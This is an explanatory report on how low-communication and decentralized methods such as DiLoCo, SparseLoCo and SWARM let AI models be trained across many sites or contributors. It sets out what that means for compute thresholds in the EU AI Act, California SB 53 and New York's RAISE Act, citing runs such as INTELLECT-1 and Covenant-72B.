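# Decentralized AI Training and Inference Networks and the Reach of Compute Governance

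## What does compute governance assume about where AI is made and by whom?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips, clusters and cloud services that supply the computing power, or "compute", developers need to train and run it. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have written it into law, mostly as duties on developers whose models take more than a fixed amount of computation to build. When these rules took shape, a leading model was normally trained in one very large data center that a single company owned or rented. Large companies now also train single models across several distant data centers, and startups have trained smaller models on machines on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections.

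### How a model is made

A modern AI model is an artificial neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers and a fixed scheme of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The numbers are called weights or parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, including someone who stole the file or downloaded it after it was published.

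Training sets the model's weights. The training program has the model predict each next word in a batch of text and measures how wrong the predictions were. It then calculates, for each weight, in which direction and how strongly a small change would reduce the error. The list of these corrections is called the gradient. The program applies the corrections and repeats the process with new batches many thousands of times. Inference is the use of the finished model, when the weights stay fixed and the hardware only computes outputs.

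A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one such multiplication or addition, and a model's training compute is the total number used to train it. This total is easy to confuse with chip speed, which has almost the same abbreviation but is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for AI hardware, performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first built for drawing images, and it suits neural networks because it does thousands of simple calculations at once. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculate that 16 of these chips, at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. On the same assumptions, reaching 10^26 FLOP in a hundred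 days would take nearly 12,000 chips.

Thousands of chips can train one model only if they stay synchronized, and how quickly they can synchronize depends on bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries per second. In data parallelism, a common arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After each batch, the groups exchange and average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a batch takes four seconds to process and the exchange takes one, so communication takes up a fifth of the time. Over the public internet, the exchange might take sixty seconds, and the same machines would spend only 6.25% of their time computing. Developers therefore put their chips in one building and connected them with specialized high-speed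 links. Newer methods need far less communication, so where training happens has become an open question.

### Why regulators chose compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., February 2024) is the founding statement of compute governance. It argues that computing power gives regulators a better point of control than any other input to AI. Governments were already acting on this idea, and the paper supplied the general argument for it. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities.

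The case for compute governance rests partly on how much compute matters to AI capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction error falls regularly as its training compute, data and size grow. Developers have responded by buying more compute. The training compute of notable models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. A regulator who watches the largest users of compute is therefore likely to be watching the developers who will build the most capable systems next.

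The rest of the argument is about control. Chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are information that anyone can easily copy once it is public. Sastry and colleagues point to four properties of chips that follow from or accompany their being physical.

Large-scale compute is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs an industrial building with permits and a high-capacity grid connection. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents (units of capacity equal to one H100 chip), but they are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sastry and colleagues concede that even a known data center reveals little about what its customers run on it.

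Compute is also *excludable*, meaning that the holder of a chip can keep others from using it, as a cloud company does when it closes an account. It is *quantifiable*, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas there is no good unit for research talent. It also has a *concentrated supply chain*. When the paper appeared, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia at the time held over 90% of the market in data-center GPU design.

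Regulators have reason to intervene in training, even though the harm comes from use, because training a frontier model still takes an installation large enough to notice. Inference takes up most of the world's AI compute because so many people use the same models, but a single copy of a model may run on a few dozen chips. Once a developer publishes the weights or a thief takes them, copies spread and no authority can expect to find them all. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment cannot by themselves guard against the most severe risks.

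The paper acknowledges that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and a worsening one, because better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year, so a capability that requires 10^25 FLOP today would require about 10^24 in two years. Specialized models can also be powerful at a small scale. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

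Sastry and colleagues also warn, in a footnote, that training may become harder to detect if it can be spread over many data centers or lower-quality hardware. In early 2024 they judged training on large numbers of linked gaming GPUs technically infeasible, though they added that nothing fundamental ruled it out. Yet the first safeguard they recommend is to exclude consumer hardware and small-scale computing from regulation entirely, to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. This exemption matters little to a regulator unless many small machines can together do the work of a large one, in which case the privacy safeguard would make training harder to detect.

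### Where the laws draw the line

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set one at 10^26 operations, which no publicly known model had reached at the time. Sastry and colleagues wrote that renting this much compute would cost at least $100 million. Their estimate was cautious, since the assumptions in their footnote (chips running at 30% of peak speed and $5.60 an hour for each H100) give about $520 million. At either price, only a large company could exceed the threshold.

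President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), but the 10^26 figure survived in California's SB 53. The law applies it to general-purpose "foundation" models and counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer (AGORA, 2025, *California SB 53 September 2025*).

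New York's RAISE Act at first combined two tests, 10^26 operations and compute costs above $100 million. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and the negotiated amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California and New York both put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a figure that Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives for New York. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three states' laws.

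Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a different kind of agreement, a model treaty that the United States and China would lead. It aims to halt progress toward superintelligence, so its limits are low.

| Instrument | Training compute | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "high impact capabilities" and systemic risk; duties to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents | In force; the Act allows changes to the threshold | Ansari |
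| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Transparency report with each new model; safety incidents reported within 15 days. Above $500 million in revenue, also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments for the state | In force since January 2026 | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Transparency reports; safety incidents reported within 72 hours. Above $500 million in revenue, also registration and a published safety framework | Takes effect January 1, 2027; registration opened in November 2026 | Bot Mutiny |
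| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Notice of training to the federal government, with safety-test results; separate reports on large clusters | Revoked January 2025 | Sastry and colleagues |
| Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | Above 10^24; lower tier above 10^22 | Ban above 10^24; approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24; registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal only | Scher and colleagues |

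The thresholds differ widely. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would have been illegal under the treaty, but it falls below every threshold now in law. The thresholds may also change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether the state should update its definitions, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under them. Ansari finds that the American and European regimes currently rely on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

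### The site and the organization

Compute governance assumes that frontier training happens in large sites that an outsider can identify, and that a single organization is accountable for each model. These assumptions have usually been true at the same time, but either can fail without the other.

Executive Order 14110 wrote the first assumption into its reporting rule for clusters, which covered only machines in a single data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a combined speed above 10^20 operations per second. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that is roughly 100,000 chips. A company with 60,000 such chips at each of two sites would not have had to report a cluster, though it would still have had to report a 10^26-operation training run across them. The wording of the treaty draft, written two years later, closes this gap. Its definition of a cluster includes chips "networked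 to perform workloads together", whether or not they share a building.

The second assumption is clearest in California, where the duties fall on "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. How this wording applies to a network of contributors is a separate legal question. Self-reporting depends on the same assumption, because somebody has to know the total compute and take responsibility for the figure.

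Policy writing has often blurred the two. Sastry and colleagues, for instance, use "decentralized training" for a run that is split between data centers, which one company could do entirely by itself. Kryś and colleagues propose separate terms. *Distributed training*, in their usage, takes place across physically distant pools of compute while a central entity coordinates it. *Decentralized training* uses compute that a community provides, without a central coordinating entity. They place both on a grid that counts parties along one side and locations along the other:

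| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralized: Grok 3 (xAI) | Distributed: GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| **Many parties** | Hypothetical: several parties pool their hardware at one site | Decentralized: INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) |

The companies in the top row moved to several sites mainly because of electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest training runs in 2025 well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. That much power is hard to get in one place. OpenAI used multiple data centers for GPT-4.5 and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5, though neither company has said how far apart they were. Using several sites does not weaken the first assumption much, because a 5-gigawatt run divided among ten sites would still draw 500 megawatts at each, far more than an office building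 uses. It does not affect the second assumption, since a regulator with a question about GPT-4.5 still knows which company to ask.

INTELLECT-1 challenges both assumptions. Prime Intellect, a startup, trained this model of about 10 billion parameters over typical internet connections, using GPUs from many contributors on different continents. Each contributor did only part of the work, and any one contributor's machines could be too few to stand out. But the model was small, and the methods behind it do not reduce the computation that training requires. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain relevant. Of the four properties in the founding case for compute governance, this kind of training threatens detectability most and hardly affects the concentration of chip manufacturing.

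Kryś and colleagues' definition of decentralized training is stricter than their example. They distinguish two ways a network can remain centralized. Centralization is algorithmic when all copies of the model synchronize through one server, and operational when an organization assigns the work, monitors the machines and manages resources. A fully decentralized network would have neither kind. Machines would join without anyone's approval, check each other's work and reorganize themselves when one dropped out. Kryś and colleagues found that no training protocol had achieved this as of mid-2025, although Prime Intellect had declared it a goal. Taken literally, "without a central coordinating entity" therefore did not describe INTELLECT-1 or any other training run at that time.

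Decentralized training is more usefully defined as training one model on hardware that many parties contribute, regardless of how much central coordination remains. The amount of coordination varies by project, which matters because a regulator can address a legal order to a company that runs the synchronization server or hands out the work.

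## How can one model be trained over ordinary internet links?

Data centers synchronize their chips over links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, several thousand times less. Researchers work around this gap by having machines exchange data less often, shrinking each exchange, and dividing the work so that less data has to cross slow links. All of these methods change the training itself, and most reduce the quality of the finished model.

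### Why data parallelism fails on slow links

Data parallelism keeps all copies of the model identical by averaging their gradients after every batch. Each time, every peer (one participant's machine or group of machines) must send and receive one number for each weight in the model.

A calculation in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a sense of the burden. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, took a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, and supposed that its peers had home connections. Each gradient value takes up 32 bits, and each peer uploads one full set and downloads another:

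2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits per update

At 60 megabits per second, one update takes about 8 days. DeepSeek trained the real model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in batches of 63 million. That makes about 235,000 updates, which would take more than 5,000 years at this speed. On the same assumptions, copies of a model could synchronize within ten minutes only if it had about 600 million parameters or fewer.

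This sum counts only communication time, so faster chips would not reduce it. Adding peers would not reduce it either, because each one still has to exchange a full gradient. The only ways to reduce it are to make fewer exchanges or to make each one smaller.

### DiLoCo: hundreds of steps between exchanges

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) cuts communication by having each peer train alone for hundreds of steps and then send only the change in its weights. The method, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, adapts a technique developed for training small models on data that never leaves users' phones.

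Let θ be the shared weights at the start of a round and k the number of peers. A round has five steps:

1. Each peer i copies θ and trains on its own part of the data for H steps, without contact with the others. It uses AdamW, the standard optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) for language models, and ends with its own weights θᵢ.
2. Each peer computes its pseudo-gradient, the difference between the old weights and its new ones: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
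3. The peers average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k.
4. An "outer" optimizer applies the average to the shared weights. It keeps a running record m of earlier movement, called momentum: m ← βm + Δ, and then θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm).
5. Every peer receives the new θ, and the next round begins.

The outer learning rate α sets the size of the step, and β sets how much past movement carries over. Douillard and colleagues settled on α = 0.7 and β = 0.9. With α = 1 and β = 0, the new weights would be the average of the peers' weights. Momentum lengthens the step when successive rounds move the weights in the same direction and shortens it when the directions conflict. A pseudo-gradient is the difference between two sets of weights and is generally not the gradient of any function, but the outer optimizer treats it as one because this works well in practice.

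The copies may drift apart during the H steps, and averaging them may then produce a bad model even if each copy is good. The 2023 experiments suggest that this does not happen at small scale. With eight peers, H = 500 and a model of 150 million parameters, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better). Data parallelism with the same total compute reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. When each peer had a 50% chance of missing any given exchange, DiLoCo's perplexity rose by only 2.1%. When the number of peers changed during training, the quality of the model depended on the total compute and hardly at all on when that compute was available.

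One baseline did better than DiLoCo, reaching a perplexity of 14.72. It used the same compute to train a single copy for eight times as many consecutive updates, which took eight times as long. Splitting the work among peers therefore saves time but wastes some of the compute. Douillard and colleagues also found diminishing returns beyond eight peers, and their largest model had only 400 million parameters.

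With DiLoCo alone, Epoch AI's example would still take more than ten years, because 235,000 updates with 500 steps between exchanges need 470 exchanges at 8 days each. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated the bandwidth that a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would require. To keep the chips computing half the time, data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo with 300 steps between exchanges needed 1.7. A company can easily buy that much capacity between two data centers, but it is nearly thirty times the typical home upload speed.

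### Removing the bursts and the waiting

In plain DiLoCo, the network is idle for most of a round, then has to carry every weight at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to even out the traffic.

They cut the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronized the fragments in turn. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, the peers exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. The total amount of data stays the same, but the peak is proportional to the size of a fragment. They also let training continue during the exchange. A peer sends its fragment, trains for a few more steps, and blends the shared version into its own when it arrives. Finally, they rounded each value from 32 bits to 4, enough for a plus or minus sign and a power of two.

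In simulations, these changes together kept chips busy 95% of the time on links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. The bandwidth needed with these changes hardly grows with model size, because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time to exchange data while the chips keep computing. Data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second for the same three sizes. The simulator ignores delays inside each site. Real training runs tested quality, but they used only two replicas (full copies of the model) and at most 4 billion parameters.

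Streaming DiLoCo still runs in lockstep, so one slow or broken machine can hold up all the others. In April 2026 Google published a version without this weakness. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divide the chips into "learners", each with its own copy of the model, and add a "syncer", a program on ordinary processors that holds the shared weights. A learner trains without pause and reports how many steps and tokens it has processed. When a fragment is due, the syncer collects it from the learners that have reported. It needs only a minimum number of them, which was one in most of the tests, and then allows a short grace period for others if there is time to spare. In the average, each learner counts in proportion to

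tokens × (tokens / steps),

where both numbers cover the work since that learner last received the fragment. A learner that has processed more data therefore has more influence. The syncer applies the outer optimizer and sends the new fragment back. A learner that returns after a failure picks up the current weights and goes on.

In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model on a mix of two generations of Google's chips, the chips did useful work 84% of the time when the system waited for all eight learners. Accepting whichever learner reported first raised this to 100%, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace period brought the score back up to 37.0 and kept the chips at 100%.

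In its main test of Decoupled DiLoCo, Google trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens with eight learners. It simulated the failures of a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which breaks down about once a year, so that some chip fails every 26 seconds. The cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work with Decoupled DiLoCo and 58% with data parallelism, even in a version that can drop failed chips and continue. The models trained by the two methods averaged 69.8 and 69.7 on text tasks. The percentages of useful time are simulated, since Google physically used only thousands of chips, but the scores come from real training in which it shrank the batches to imitate the failures. In much shorter runs, of up to 141 billion tokens, Decoupled DiLoCo matched data parallelism at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Google has not published a comparison above 9 billion parameters.

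Decoupled DiLoCo is a tool for distributed training, in which one company owns all the machines and runs the syncer, but it still widens the range of hardware that can join a run. In another test, the team started with four learners and at times added up to twelve more, to simulate borrowing chips that sit idle at night elsewhere. The extra chips cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% under data parallelism. A developer could use this method to assemble a large run from older chips and spare capacity at many ordinary sites.

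### Sending a few values out of thousands

The remaining saving lies in the size of each message. A DiLoCo pseudo-gradient contains a value for every weight, although most weights move very little in any one round. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, introduced SparseLoCo, which keeps DiLoCo's local steps and sends only the largest movements. Each peer i keeps a store eᵢ of everything that it has not yet sent. After its H local steps it computes

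aᵢ = βeᵢ + Δᵢ
sᵢ = Q(Top-k(aᵢ))
eᵢ ← aᵢ − sᵢ

and sends sᵢ. All peers then subtract the average of these messages, multiplied by the outer learning rate, from the shared weights.

Top-k selection divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and keeps the k values in each block furthest from zero. Q is quantization, which rounds each selected value to one of four levels, so two bits can identify it. A short table sent with the message lists the levels. The last line is error feedback, which returns whatever selection and rounding removed to the store for later rounds.

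Error feedback makes such severe selection workable. Suppose a weight should move by 0.3 in every round, but only values above 1 rank among the top k. With β = 0.95, the setting Sarfi and colleagues use, the stored amount grows from 0.3 to 0.59, 0.86 and 1.11, and the peer sends it in the fourth round. The peer therefore sends small, steady changes after a delay, while small random ones mostly cancel out in the stored amount.

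Simply adding top-k selection to DiLoCo works badly. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the outer momentum keeps repeating the few large values it receives until they dominate the updates. They therefore removed the outer momentum and used the store in its place, since the store also carries movement over from earlier rounds. In an experiment that supports this reading, they gave each peer its own momentum and regularly deleted its largest entries, much as sending values removes them from the store. The final loss (the average prediction error on unseen text) was 2.761, almost the same as DiLoCo's 2.760. Without any momentum it was 2.868.

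The largest use of SparseLoCo so far is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained over the internet. They report compressing each message more than 146-fold, and the figure is easy to derive. Peers sent 64 of every 4,096 values. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block, because 12 bits can number 4,096 places. Uncompressed values take 32 bits each:

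- full block: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits
- compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits
- ratio: 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146

Most of the compressed message consists of positions. In theory, 7.4 bits per position would be enough, which would raise the saving to about 219-fold. Lidin and colleagues found that encoding the positions this tightly took too long, so they kept the simple 12-bit numbers. The peers also exchanged messages only once every 30 steps, so each uploaded about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent a full 32-bit gradient at every step.

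Downloads shrink less than uploads. Peers in a data center can sum their gradients in transit, so each receives only the total. In Covenant-72B, each peer instead downloaded a separate message from every other peer, up to nineteen in all.

Lidin and colleagues report about 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. They also report that no peer exceeded 110 megabits per second up or 500 down. These figures are inconsistent. At 896 bits per block, one message for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second takes more than two minutes, and downloading nineteen of them at 500 takes about ten minutes. The figures would be consistent if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times higher. In that case, the peers would have had connections of around 4 gigabits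 per second, which are normal in data centers but rare in homes.

How much this compression harms quality depends on the settings. In tests by Sarfi and colleagues with a 512-million-parameter model, eight peers and 15 local steps, ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69 and DiLoCo 2.76. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 when it sent 3.1% of the values and 2.74 when it sent 1.6%, the share used for Covenant-72B. With sixteen peers and 50 local steps, SparseLoCo at 1.6% did worse than DiLoCo, 2.92 against 2.87, and had to send at least twice as many values to do better. Longer gaps between exchanges leave more changes to send, so a network cannot push both infrequent exchanges and heavy compression to the limit at once. Rounding each value to two bits worked as well as using 32, but rounding to one bit raised the loss to 4.79.

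### Splitting the model between peers

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require each peer to hold the whole model. For Covenant-72B, this meant at least eight Nvidia B200 chips per peer, which rules out nearly all privately owned computers. Pipeline parallelism instead divides the model, giving each peer a few consecutive layers. Layers are the successive calculations a neural network applies to its input. Each peer receives the output of the previous layers, called activations, applies its own layers and sends the result to the next peer. During the correction phase, gradients travel back along the same route. The traffic is mainly activations, and its volume does not depend directly on the number of weights.

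Splitting a model across peers requires them to communicate within every training step, but *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin et al., 2023) showed why this becomes easier over slow links as models grow. Suppose each layer multiplies two n × n tables of numbers. The multiplication takes on the order of n³ operations, while the result that the peer must send has only n² entries. If n doubles, computing takes eight times as long and sending takes four times as long, so sending takes half as long relative to computing. The paper calls this the square-cube law, after the rule in physics that an object's volume grows faster than its surface area.

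They then measured the effect on V100 chips, an older Nvidia model, linked at 500 megabits per second. With layers the size of those in BERT, a small language model from 2018, the chips were busy 18% of the time. With layers as large as GPT-3's, they were busy 82% of the time. Adding 100 milliseconds of delay, roughly the delay between continents, reduced these figures to 3% and 60%.

The law also means that a faster chip finishes its layers sooner and then waits longer for the network. In a test with compressed activations, cheap T4 chips reached 92% of the speed they would have had on a perfect network, while the much faster A100s reached only 66% of theirs. Pipelines over the internet therefore suit slower chips better than those frontier developers buy.

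An ordinary pipeline also stops when a peer leaves. SWARM avoids this by assigning several peers to each stage and choosing a new route for every piece of work. Faster peers receive more work. If a peer fails to answer, the sender tries another at the same stage, and every few minutes peers move from underused stages to overloaded ones. Ryabinin and colleagues ran the system for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud machines that the provider could withdraw at any moment. The model improved at about the same rate as one trained conventionally on 128 A100s. It had only about 1 billion separate weights but reused them so often that it took as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model.

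Pluralis Research, a startup, has since reduced the traffic further. According to Epoch AI, its "Protocol Models" confine the activations to a small subspace, so peers can send a much shorter list of numbers from which the full list can be rebuilt. This makes the activations up to 100 times smaller to send. Pluralis used the method to train a model with 8 billion parameters, and another with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers. Both are far smaller than Covenant-72B, but the method lets machines with little memory take part, and no peer needs to hold the whole model.

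### Why reinforcement learning tolerates slow links

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many attempts, known as reasoning traces, at each problem. The program scores each attempt against the others at that problem, and training makes the better ones more likely.

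Writing the traces takes more chip-hours than computing the updates, because a chip has to reread the model's weights for each new token and spends most of its time waiting for its own memory. Peers can write traces independently, and a peer that only writes traces sends back kilobytes of text, whereas a gradient takes up gigabytes.

The peer still needs new weights from time to time. A 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight is 64 gigabytes, which takes about 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every peer would have to wait for this download after each update. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets peers keep writing traces with an old version of the model, often two to five updates behind, while the new one downloads. The traces are then slightly out of date, but developers accept this to keep the chips from sitting idle.

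Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 in this way, starting from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The training nodes discarded every group of traces with identical scores, because such scores give no basis for encouraging one attempt over another. Each update therefore needed more traces, which moved more of the work to the outlying peers. According to Epoch AI, these peers used four times as much compute as the training nodes. A smaller group of machines still computed the updates, and somebody had to pretrain the starting model. A network can use reinforcement learning over the internet to improve a capable open model that it did not build.

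### What low-communication training costs

Low-communication training usually gives a somewhat worse model for the same amount of compute. Charles and colleagues at Google measured this penalty most systematically. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight replicas, tuned the settings for each combination, and then checked their predictions at 4 and 10 billion parameters. Sarfi and colleagues went up to 32 replicas, but with smaller models. The table gives the difference in loss from ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

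| Measured by | Method | Replicas | Steps between exchanges | Model size | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | DiLoCo | 8 | 30 | 35 million | +3.9% |
| Charles and colleagues | DiLoCo | 8 | 30 | 2.4 billion | +1.1% |
| Charles and colleagues | DiLoCo | 4 | 30 | 10 billion | +0.3% |
| Charles and colleagues | DiLoCo | 2 | 30 | 10 billion | −0.2% |
| Sarfi and colleagues | DiLoCo | 32 | 15 | 512 million | +4.8% |
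| Sarfi and colleagues | DiLoCo | 32 | 50 | 512 million | +8.9% |
| Sarfi and colleagues | SparseLoCo, best setting | 32 | 50 | 512 million | +7.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and it rises with the number of replicas and the time between exchanges. With two replicas, it disappears at large model sizes because the outer momentum itself improves training. Charles and colleagues found this improvement even with a single replica.

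A gap in loss that looks small as a percentage can take a lot of extra compute to close. Epoch AI therefore converted the results of Charles and colleagues into compute and concluded that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to losing a third of it. A network with eight replicas would need about 1.5 times as much compute to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI then "naively" extrapolated to a factor of about 6 for 10,000 nodes. This follows if every further eightfold increase multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, since 10,000 is roughly 8 to the power of 4.4, and 1.5 to the power of 4.4 is about 6.

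The 1.5 is based on measured losses, but the 6 is an extrapolation to more than a thousand times the number of replicas that Charles and colleagues tested. The 6 may be too high for large models, because it assumes the same factor for each eightfold increase in replicas, whatever the model's size. The measured gap for eight replicas fell by more than two-thirds between the smallest model and the one with 2.4 billion parameters. The 6 may also be too low for a real network, where slow links would mean more steps between exchanges. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data, with 30 steps between exchanges, predicts a gap of about 4% at 32 replicas. Sarfi and colleagues measured more than twice that with 50 steps.

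The number of replicas can also be smaller than the number of machines. If a hundred peers share each copy of the model in a pipeline, 10,000 peers make up only a hundred replicas, and the same rule gives a factor of about 2.5. Nobody has yet shown such a combination working at that scale.

Legal compute thresholds are based on all the operations a developer performs, including those wasted because of this penalty. If the factor of 6 is right, a network of 10,000 replicas that reaches the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP will have produced a model about as good as one that a single data center could train with less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Thresholds written with data centers in mind would therefore apply to decentralized models at a lower level of capability, provided that someone counts the operations.

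## How large and how capable are decentralized models, and how far could they grow?

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest model that a network of separate participants had pretrained over the internet. Training it took about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025, and its test scores are close to those of a good open model from 2023. But Covenant-72B took eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, a decentralized model from late 2024. Laws with compute thresholds will cover decentralized models only if this growth continues, and published forecasts disagree about how far it can go.

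### The main runs

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of data: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For Covenant-72B this gives

6 × 72.7 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The table below uses the same rule for Consilience 40B, a model from the startup Nous Research. The estimate for INTELLECT-1 comes from Epoch AI. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report a measured total for Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis Research trained between May 14 and June 23, 2026.

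| Model | Date | Parameters | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved nodes with 112 H100s |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved contributors only |
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect) | 2025 | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning on an existing model | – | More than 800 nodes |
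| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | March 2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 peers in all, 16.9 at a time on average; open |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 outside nodes in all, about 60 at a time; open, with hardware checks |

The last two rows list runs as "open", and the companies behind them call them permissionless, but both runs set conditions on participation. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join Covenant-72B, but a scoring system decided whose updates entered the model. Pluralis ran a gatekeeping service that tested each machine, checked that its software was unmodified and assigned it a part of the model.

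INTELLECT-2 is weaker evidence for decentralized training than one might infer from its 800 nodes. The nodes generated practice answers to further train QwQ-32B, an open model that Alibaba had already trained to reason, so most of the finished model's ability came from Alibaba's data centers. Only the difference between the two models can be credited to the network, and measuring whether decentralization helped or hurt would require repeating the same reinforcement learning in a single cluster. Prime Intellect ran its next and larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

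### What Covenant-72B achieved

The final version of Covenant-72B took 6,190 training rounds of about 21 minutes each, or three months in total. Its chips were computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1, whose peers computed for 38 minutes and then synchronized for more than 8. This improvement probably depended on data-center connections, since the link speeds that Lidin and colleagues state are too low for Covenant-72B's short exchanges.

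Each peer uploaded its update to a storage account at Cloudflare, a large internet company, and the other peers downloaded it from there.

The network used little hardware. Covenant AI capped contributors at 20 per round. If each peer had the minimum of eight B200s, at most 160 B200s contributed to any one update, and about 135 did on average. In each round, a peer processed 30 batches of 192 passages, each 2,048 tokens long. That comes to 11.8 million tokens and, by the six-operations rule, about 4.3 × 10^15 operations per second for each peer. The whole network therefore ran at roughly 7 × 10^16 operations per second, which fewer than 200 H100s could match at 40% of their peak speed.

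On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the network used updates from 16.9 of them. Covenant AI planned for some surplus so that a replacement would be ready whenever a peer dropped out, but nearly a third of the submitted updates never reached the model. The 4.8 × 10^23 total excludes the computation that produced those unused updates.

The team also had trouble recruiting peers at times. Partway through, it had so few that getting through the planned data would take longer, so it held the learning rate (the size of each correction) flat for 13,500 steps. When progress later stalled, it cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65. Strangers supplied the computation, but this one team ran the project, and it did the final fine-tuning, which turned the model into a chatbot, outside the network.

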